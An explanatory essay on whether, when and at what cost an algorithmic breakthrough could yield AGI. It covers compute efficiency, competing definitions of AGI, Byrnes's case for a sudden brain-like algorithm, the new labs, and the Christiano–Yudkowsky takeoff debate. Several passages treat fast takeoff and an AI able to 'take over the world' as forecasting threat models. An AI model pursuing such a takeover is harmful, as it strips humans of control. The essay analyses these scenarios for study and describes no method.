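# An algorithmic breakthrough to artificial general intelligence: whether, when, at what running cost, and what it would mean for governance

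## What would count as an algorithmic breakthrough to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build it. So far they have improved their systems by using more computing power and data, and by finding better methods of turning computing power into ability. An algorithmic breakthrough is a method that yields, in one step, a gain that would have taken years at the earlier rate of progress.

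One AI laboratory might find such a method, or several in quick succession, in the late 2020s and reach AGI as a result. How likely this seems depends partly on how large an advance must be to count as a breakthrough and on what counts as AGI. Researchers disagree about both.

### How laboratories make and run a model

Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text. Each is a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next "token" (a word or word fragment). The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the Google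 vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas points out to Musser that predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

Engineers track pretraining by watching the loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has never seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, averaged over all tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8 and a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

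A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but is not much good at carrying out a job. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its makers intend). The current paradigm, or broad way of building AI, is to train an LLM on text and then by reinforcement learning.

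Running the finished model is called inference, and it costs money every time. OpenAI charges $10 for each million tokens customers send to Astra through its programming interface and $50 for each million the model produces (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). A model that works through a long chain of steps before it answers produces many more tokens, so a hard question can cost far more than an easy one.

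### Compute, efficiency and their product

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a laboratory uses to create a model. Some laws and voluntary rules include a compute threshold, which takes effect when training passes a set number of FLOP.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of performance. To put a number on it, researchers choose a base year and divide the compute that the base-year methods needed by the compute that the new methods need for the same result. Effective compute then combines the hardware and the methods:

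effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year

Suppose training a model to a given score took 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year, and three years later better methods reach the same score with 10²⁴. Efficiency has risen tenfold, so a laboratory that now uses 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷. Its model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on ten times as many chips. In this formula, a breakthrough would be a jump in the efficiency term while the physical term stayed the same, so it would not require a new data center.

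The formula treats efficiency as a single number, but no single number describes a scale-dependent algorithm, whose advantage grows with training compute. Such an algorithm might save half the compute in a small experiment and nine-tenths in the largest training run, so researchers working with small models would underestimate its advantage.

### Counting a jump in years

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, proposes measuring a sudden advance by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. In computer chess, for example, the ratings of the best programs jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress.

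If algorithmic efficiency normally multiplies by r each year and a new method multiplies it by G at once, the jump equals ln G ÷ ln r years of normal progress. At an illustrative normal rate of 3 times a year, a sudden 100-fold gain equals ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. A ten-year jump would need a gain of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 times. AI Impacts considers jumps of more than ten years rare in any technology.

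These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. The same 100-fold gain would equal 6.6 years of progress if efficiency had been doubling each year, but only 2 years if it had been rising tenfold. The faster a field is already improving, the harder it is for a single discovery to stand out. AI Impacts also concedes that choosing how to extrapolate past progress takes judgment.

The measure fails when there is no past trend to extrapolate. AI Impacts gives the example of the first scooter of a certain brand, which took the number of such scooters from zero to one and so, by this measure, delivered infinitely many years of progress in a day. It handles these cases separately, because a novelty that matters should also cause a jump in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The same problem arises in AI, where new tests appear constantly.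 ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, dates from March 2026. By September the best score for an OpenAI model had risen from 7.8% to 99.9%, though the later score was achieved with software that helped the model keep track of its own reasoning. Because the test had only six months of history, nobody can say how many years of progress that rise was worth.

Discoveries could also come in a rapid series, with each advance making the next come a little sooner. AI Impacts does not class such a feedback loop as a discontinuity in the strict sense, because no single step is a jump, but it adds that a fast enough loop would look much like one from the outside. A laboratory that made five years' progress in five months through dozens of modest improvements would pose many of the same problems for its rivals and its government as one that did it in an afternoon.

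### Four events under one name

People who say that a breakthrough will "bring AGI" may mean any of four events: someone finds the idea, a laboratory uses it to build a system that reaches AGI, the system becomes cheap enough for wide use, or the world changes. These events could be years apart, so a forecast of one should not be read as a forecast of the others.

Years can pass between the publication of an idea and a system that shows its value. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, in 2017. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after much larger training runs and much more work. A new paradigm might need less scaling and development, or it might fail when someone tries it at full scale.

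AI Impacts sets out one argument that AGI would move quickly from the laboratory to wide use. Searching for a design for AGI should take much more computing than training one system, and training should take much more than running it, so a laboratory that succeeded would already own the chips to run a vast number of copies. Recent experience gives less reason to expect this. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but at first opened it to only a limited set of customers, partly so that it could add computing capacity for what a spokesperson called "a very large model".

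GPT-6 Astra's record score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. With a plainer setup, in which the model could rely only on its own notes, it scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000. The foundation had paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The cheaper run would match that cost per game only if the test set had nearly 1,500 games, and it has far fewer. Both setups used the same model, but the better way of managing its memory raised the score and cut the cost. Ordinary engineering of this sort can close some of the gap between a laboratory result and an affordable product.

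Widespread use of a technology does not immediately transform an economy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after its release in 2023. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) recounts an August 2026 interview in which he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. He has access to OpenAI's own programming agent but still copies, pastes and keeps his to-do lists as he did twenty years ago. He had already told an audience in December 2024, as the journalist Alex Heath reported at the time, that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less".

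The events don't have to come in order, since change can start well before AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the dispute over Astra, cites a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. It also cites a European Central Bank survey in which the firms that used AI most heavily were more likely to be adding staff.

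### Where the line for AGI lies

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has never had a settled meaning. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on technology and international security, but few people noticed, and a group of AI researchers independently came up with the same name a few years later.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's *AGI*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, which evaluates AI systems, itself uses a stricter definition, under which an AI must be able to take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and do it as well as experts would, even on complicated projects that run for months. AI may meet OpenAI's definition years before it meets METR's. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects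 that the amount of work that is economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition because the labor market had changed.

ARC Prize defines AGI by learning rather than output, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence of efficient learning, at least inside a game. ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI early, raised a more basic objection when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first.

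Some researchers who doubt that LLMs can ever reach AGI prefer a practical test of whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. By that standard, AGI was not close in September 2026. Huxiu reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco on its own fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. The choice of required success rate explains some of the disagreement about Astra. According to the same article, the model could work alone on tasks that take about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks that take 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

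At the other extreme, Agüera y Arcas holds that the first capable language models were already AGI. He distinguishes generality from skill, and argues that those models were general even though they were not very good.

Whether AGI requires a breakthrough depends largely on how AGI is defined. If Agüera y Arcas is right, AGI has already arrived without one. Under OpenAI's definition, steady improvement of current models might be enough. But anyone whose definition requires learning efficiently from little data will naturally expect AGI to need a new kind of algorithm, because that is where pretraining on enormous amounts of text looks weakest.

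OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, but did not officially call it AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge for themselves, and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this reply in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and reads it as marketing.

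Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year. The model was trained on Nvidia's chips. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

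Brockman said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, and Forlini reports his view that it came in bits and pieces instead. His announcement of the AGI era therefore did not describe a breakthrough in the sense of a single jump.

### Three views of what comes next

Some researchers think LLMs lack something essential and expect a breakthrough in which a new and fairly simple kind of algorithm supplies it in one very large step.

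Others expect more compute and a long series of improvements to lead gradually to AGI. Altman took this side when he said that AGI would need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and no big one, in a Forbes profile quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

Some expect AI systems that do AI research to produce a burst of advances. This burst could grow into a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

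## The case for a sudden breakthrough by a new kind of algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity, expected AGI to come from a small team rather than a large industry. In his scenario, the team's program needs very little hardware and keeps improving its own design. Within months, or even days, it goes from unimpressive to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. LLMs later came from large companies with enormous data centers, and most AI safety researchers now think the scenario is extremely unlikely or already refuted.

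Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that they gave up on it too soon. Byrnes works on making brain-like AI safe and hopes nobody builds it before that work is finished. He differs from Yudkowsky on one point. Yudkowsky relied heavily on AI that does AI research, but Byrnes thinks the jump would come even without it, because the new algorithm would be so much better than the old ones.

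### The brain as proof that a better algorithm exists

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He takes it to be a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns everything else. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, but these have produced only toy simulations. If any of the theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks and runs companies. So an algorithm that can reach AGI exists, but decades of work have failed to uncover it.

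A similar argument applies to the whole brain, even if the cortex is less uniform than claimed. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Evolution had little time to add much after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and life on the African savannah didn't require designing rockets. Yet people with essentially the same brain later worked out farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that LLMs don't have it.

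The genome limits how long the recipe can be, but a short recipe can still be hard to find. The recipe also covers only what a brain starts with, so it should be compared with the program that trains an LLM, which is also short, rather than with the finished model and its billions of parameters. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that thirty pages could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's systems.

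And 750 megabytes leaves room for many separate tricks. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, also thinks LLMs are missing something, but expects a strong mind to need many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found few. If Tsvi is right, researchers will probably find the rest piecemeal, and no single discovery will be enough.

How little experience people need is better evidence that something is missing. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles. The comparison is unfair as it stands, because the teenager has already spent years learning about objects, motion and other people. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much such background matters by disguising the objects in a simple platform game. The time people needed to finish it rose from under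 two minutes to over twenty.

Byrnes accepts this and proposes a fairer test. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it can use, and then get thirty hours in a car. He says no known algorithm would learn to drive that way. If one could, the self-driving companies would have taken this much easier route.

Size may explain part of the gap, because the brain has around 150 trillion connections and larger networks generally need less data. But under the standard formula that relates an LLM's loss to its size and its data, even unlimited size would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten. That is far less than the gap between the perhaps 100 million words a twelve-year-old has heard and the tens of trillions of tokens a leading LLM trains on. Children also see and touch the world, but people born blind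 grow up just as intelligent, so visual data can't be the main explanation.

### Why LLMs might not be that algorithm

Byrnes says LLMs will never reach ASI, whatever developers add to them, though he concedes that he could be wrong. He doesn't try to prove the claim in the essay, but he explains how he thinks LLMs differ from brains. In his view, LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them impressive abilities but naturally limits them to what people already know.

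Byrnes says that a person who hears a baffling remark tries to make sense of it, whereas an LLM in training learns to produce the same remark in the same context. He also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says an LLM that had never seen a grammatical sentence would not do that. Other kinds of AI have done a little of this. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel got groups of simulated agents to develop a simple code of their own, with meanings the researchers could interpret.

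The difference matters most when a system has to take on a new job. To get an LLM to run a restaurant, developers might collect years of emails and files from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant and use it for reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to learn to run a restaurant, do industrial design or operate an unfamiliar robot the way a person does, by trying it and getting better within hours. Many of his opponents also expect AI to master new jobs without human help, but they think other AIs will do the development work, whereas he thinks that work will be unnecessary.

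### Why it would arrive suddenly, and from a small group

An LLM becomes useful long before it becomes AGI, because copying people produces partial competence at almost everything. A brain-like system would not gain competence this way. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. Few people would care about such a system until it could use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. By the time it could, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems, and getting past human level would take only a little more work and training.

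Byrnes expects that getting from the first result that looks relevant to AGI to ASI will take zero to thirty person-years of research, so a team of fifteen would need two years at most. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which LLMs take over AI research, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes does not rule out that a single training run could do it in a week. Once an algorithm worked at all, developers could give it more neurons and more speed than any brain has, and copy it freely. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would suddenly make sense.

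The group could be small because the computing would be cheap. Different learning algorithms turn compute into performance at different rates, so Byrnes sees no reason to expect the LLM scaling curves to apply. He guesses that the new kind would need a thousandth of the training compute that LLMs used in 2022, perhaps a single gaming GPU. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his figure would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A team with such low bills would not need investors or customers. It would have little reason to release an early version when its engineers could spend the time improving it, so ASI might arrive before the public had used any earlier system of the same kind.

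The commenter under the essay accepts that a new paradigm may come but expects people to notice it in advance. Its first working version would be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, so it would appear in a huge data center rather than a basement. Somebody with a large cluster would have a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train ASI on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with LLMs, or train it to imitate people, to get useful products early.

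AlphaZero supports the case for a sudden breakthrough less than it appears to. Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, and the commenter estimates that AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to play far better than the best human as it needs to play at a skilled human level.

Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the system do impressive work yet kept it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't think what that bottleneck would be. The commenter suggests compute efficiency, which took a long time to improve in every earlier paradigm. On present evidence the commenter's guess is better, though that evidence comes from algorithms that Byrnes considers irrelevant to the one he has in mind.

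### Invention as a search over separate ideas

Some people who expect a new paradigm also appeal to the history of invention. Evolution makes small changes to a genome and training makes small changes to a network's parameters, and these can add up to large ones because the intermediate versions also work. Inventors have no such continuous path. Nobody arrived at the airplane by improving a carriage one part at a time, or at the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT. Inventors combine ideas from other fields, often unfashionable ones. If AGI is invented the same way, it will come from a line of research that most people now ignore, and further work on LLMs will not lead there.

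A break in design doesn't have to bring a jump in performance. The car was a new kind of machine, but a car of 1910 was only a little better than a horse. New kinds of machine tend to start out worse than the old ones, and buyers switch when the new kind becomes slightly better. The transformer fits this pattern fairly well. It replaced a different kind of network, but researchers had introduced attention, its central mechanism, three years earlier and used it to improve machine translation. The history of invention makes it more believable that something else will replace LLMs. Byrnes's argument that the change will be sudden still depends on his claim that a system that doesn't learn by imitation stays useless until it is almost superhuman.

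### The laboratories betting on something else

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent about twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta. He left in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He thinks LLMs lack the ability to foresee the consequences of their own actions. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, quotes him saying he cannot imagine a truly intelligent agent without that ability.

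LeCun wants AI to acquire a "world model", an internal simulation of how things behave, by watching the world. 蒋 describes a 2024 study that shows what can go wrong without one. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model could give sensible routes but did badly when asked for a detour, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys and had no usable map.

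LeCun's preferred method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compact summary of what happens next instead of every pixel. If a glass falls off a table, JEPA should predict that the glass will break, without predicting the path of each splinter. In a September 2026 lecture, covered in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), he said that pixel prediction was the wrong goal and that language and tokens alone would never get AI into the physical world.

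The technical results are mixed so far. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May gave JEPA's training target a firmer mathematical basis, but also showed that current JEPA models remain brittle. LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July, according to a conference report by Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. 蒋 quotes a skeptic, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who says "world model" has become a label for everything current AI lacks. Nobody has established what a world model should contain, or whether a good internal picture of physics would produce general intelligence.

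LeCun and Byrnes both expect LLMs to fail, but they disagree about the danger of replacing them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Byrnes considers the search for a more powerful paradigm the most dangerous work in AI and complains that the people doing it present it as a safer alternative to LLMs.

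Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, runs Safe Superintelligence. In late 2025 he said that today's models generalize much worse than people do, which is close to Byrnes's complaint, but his company has said very little publicly about how it plans to fix this. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near. If the headline is right, Sutskever is looking for a better kind of language model, not a replacement for language models. He also seems to expect to need more than one GPU. In July his company gained access to Vera Rubin, an Nvidia computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

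David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, because human data will run out as a source of progress. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue that idea. Of all these projects, his sounds most like the system Byrnes fears, since it aims to do without imitation. Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in 2024 to work on world models. Louis Castricato turned to AI for the physical world after more than seven years of studying LLMs, when he had begun to feel he was "hitting a dead end" (AP, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

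Capable people with a lot of money suspect that LLMs lack something, but they disagree about what it is. LeCun says prediction, Sutskever says generalization and Silver says experience. These could be three descriptions of the one undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes believes in, or three of the many separate ideas that Tsvi expects. The funding also doesn't fit well with the idea that someone could build AGI in a basement, since investors who put $7 billion into a company presumably expect it to need more than a few graphics cards.

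### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes considers the objection that a far better algorithm would be worth a fortune, so somebody should have found it by now. He associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that inventors could have made years earlier, but he lists some exceptions. These include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where the batter usually hits the ball. He also mentions causal inference, which confused statisticians for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

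Most of these cases are poor matches for AI. For example, no industry was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases. Chain reactions are a closer match, but they depended on advances in nuclear physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may likewise depend on some piece of understanding we don't yet have. His examples show that people can overlook a valuable idea for a long time, but not that this happens often in a field where thousands of well-paid researchers are looking. AI Impacts' finding that ten-year jumps are rare in any technology is evidence that it doesn't.

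A different reply is that researchers could not afford to look until recently. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP over the years in which a person grows up and learns. Spread over thirty years, that is some 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

3 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (30 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

In 2025 a training run of that size cost about $200,000, and on current trends it should cost about $30,000 by 2030. That is a fall of nearly a third each year. If prices had also fallen at that rate since 2012, when few researchers worked on deep learning, the same run would have cost about $28 million then. Researchers need many failed attempts to discover an algorithm, and only a few organizations could then have paid for even one attempt on this scale. If AGI requires roughly as much computation as a human brain performs during childhood,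 the serious search for its algorithm began only recently.

This reply works better for other believers in a new paradigm than for Byrnes. His algorithm needs only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or some $13,000 of computing in 2025. At the same rate of price decline, a run would have cost less than $300,000 in 2017, and plenty of laboratories could have paid for dozens. The lower his estimate of the cost, the longer researchers have been able to afford a run, and the odder it is that they missed the algorithm. He can't explain this by the price of computing, though he can still say that the idea is hard to find, which is what he thinks anyway.

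RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, three attempts to replace the transformer, process text differently from it and roughly match it without clearly beating it. One explanation is that network designs matter little once they are good enough, so that most of the gains come from scale and a new design won't bring a leap either. But developers train these rivals much as they train the transformer, on the same sort of text, to make the same sort of prediction, by small adjustments to their parameters. If that whole approach is what limits the transformer, it would limit these rivals too. Their results are therefore decent evidence against a breakthrough from a new way of arranging the network, but little evidence about whether a new way of learning could bring one.

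*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal by the essayist Gwern, suggests that the brain's advantage may come from how it trains. Developers would train a network far larger than the task seems to need by changing its parameters in very large, noisy steps. The network would perform poorly until almost the end of training and then settle into a solution that generalizes unusually well. Researchers who stopped an experiment early would think it had failed, which would help explain why nobody had found the method. Laboratories would also get little warning of success.

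### What the mathematics of 2026 does to the argument

In 2025 Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of an important problem that remained unsolved simply because it was hard, despite a $1 million prize. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related question. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published the same month, called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

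Three months later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* on November 26. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

Part of Byrnes's point holds up fairly well. A problem that had gone unsolved for more than a century and a half was solved within months of a report that it was no closer to a solution, so a long history of failure is weak evidence that no answer exists. But an LLM helped produce the proof, which counts against his claim that LLMs cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

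In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi's opponent, a researcher named Abram, explained how training could raise the limit on what a model can do. A model that only imitates can at best match what people write. When developers reward it for answers that people prefer, the limit becomes what people can recognize as good. When a program grades the answers, the model can learn whatever reasoning leads to correct results, even if no human has reasoned that way. Mathematics suits this method well, because a computer can check a proof even if no person knew how to write it.

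Before the Riemann proof, Byrnes had already narrowed his claim. He accepted that LLMs do very well where they have both human concepts to draw on and automatic checks, but he described their new results as modest additions that mathematicians could absorb with existing concepts. AlphaZero, by contrast, built a whole body of knowledge about chess and Go within three days. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to call modest, and mathematicians don't always absorb these results easily. After AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, one mathematician told Fortune (2026) that the result was checkable, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." The lack of a story could mean that the model had a new idea, or that it searched for a very long time through combinations of old ones.

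The claim that LLMs can't go beyond human knowledge is therefore wrong as a general rule. Byrnes can still argue that the limit holds for work that no program can grade. His own example is founding a company, and no program can check a business plan in advance the way it can check a proof. The failure of the AI shopkeeper in San Francisco fits his argument.

The new mathematics is stronger evidence against another of Byrnes's predictions, that LLMs would help in the search for the next paradigm only as useful tools, like Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. A library does not prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the missing algorithm is as short and elegant as he believes, and if cheap experiments can test it, finding it looks much more like the work LLMs now do well than like running a shop. He says he wouldn't much mind being wrong about who finds it, since his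 worry is what happens afterward. But if he is wrong, the discovery might come from a large laboratory with thousands of AI researchers rather than from a few people in a basement.

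## The case for gradual progress

Gradual progress can still be very fast. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and the world economy has never come close to that. Christiano called this a slow takeoff only because others expected AGI to arrive without such a period first.

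### A worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so someone usually builds the worse one first. He also argues that an AI slightly worse than AGI would be almost as useful, so it would already have changed the world by the time AGI arrived.

He supports this with an economic argument. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have paid for an AI that could transform the economy. Somebody probably would have built that earlier AI, because it would have earned them enormous profits for those six months.

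Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Christiano said that a single AI project often goes from useless to working when someone adds a missing trick, but that the best system in a field rarely jumps like this because its builders have already used the easy tricks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players, seemed to be an exception. Christiano explained that individual programmers had built the best Go programs until a large laboratory took over, and he thought that even then the jump was equal to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to be spending trillions of dollars on AI before AGI arrived, which would make it very hard for anyone to leap ahead.

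Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and discussed Codex, OpenAI's then-new programming assistant. Christiano thought it was still useless and guessed that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Programming assistants improved through a long series of releases, as Christiano expected, but he badly underestimated the pace. Four doublings from $10 million make $160 million, but in December 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within about six months of its general release.

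Christiano was not certain that progress would be gradual. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky accepted that a worse version would come first, but he doubted that it would come much earlier or do much. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was just short of sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did so. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and the ratio between their sizes determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. At a ratio of 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. So a tiny improvement can have an abrupt effect, but Yudkowsky still needs a reason to think AI has a critical point like this. The reason he gave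 most often was human evolution.

### From apes to humans

The human and chimpanzee lineages split only about seven million years ago. Alexander says the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. If AI works the same way, a small change in design might turn a useful tool into AGI.

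Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it left easy improvements unused. Alexander compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. When the company finally creates one, sales shoot up, but only because the managers had neglected something obvious for years. AI companies want their products to be useful, so they should find such improvements early.

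AI Impacts gives much the same reply and adds that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which lets people share what they learn. It also doubts that extra computing power will cause a sudden leap, because if more hardware brings very large gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it before they reach AGI.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest number of genetic changes to an ape produced a huge range of new abilities, so AI developers might come across a similar change. He accused Christiano of assuming that progress is smooth by default and then explaining away every exception. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo set out to criticize Christiano's reply, but moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

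Christiano's reply works well for abilities that developers deliberately try to improve, but less well for by-products of pretraining, which rewards a network only for predicting text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate even though nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Such by-products are rather like human mathematical ability, which evolved without being selected for. But developers test each new model for useful by-products, so they would probably notice a half-formed ability and start improving it.

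### What happened in other technologies

Since people can find a historical analogy for either side, AI Impacts counted sudden jumps in past progress instead. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) gathered data on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

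AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that it chose its trends without a formal procedure and looked for technologies likely to have had jumps in progress, so its results overstate how common jumps are. Even so, only 12 of the 38 trends had a large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of those jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
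| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
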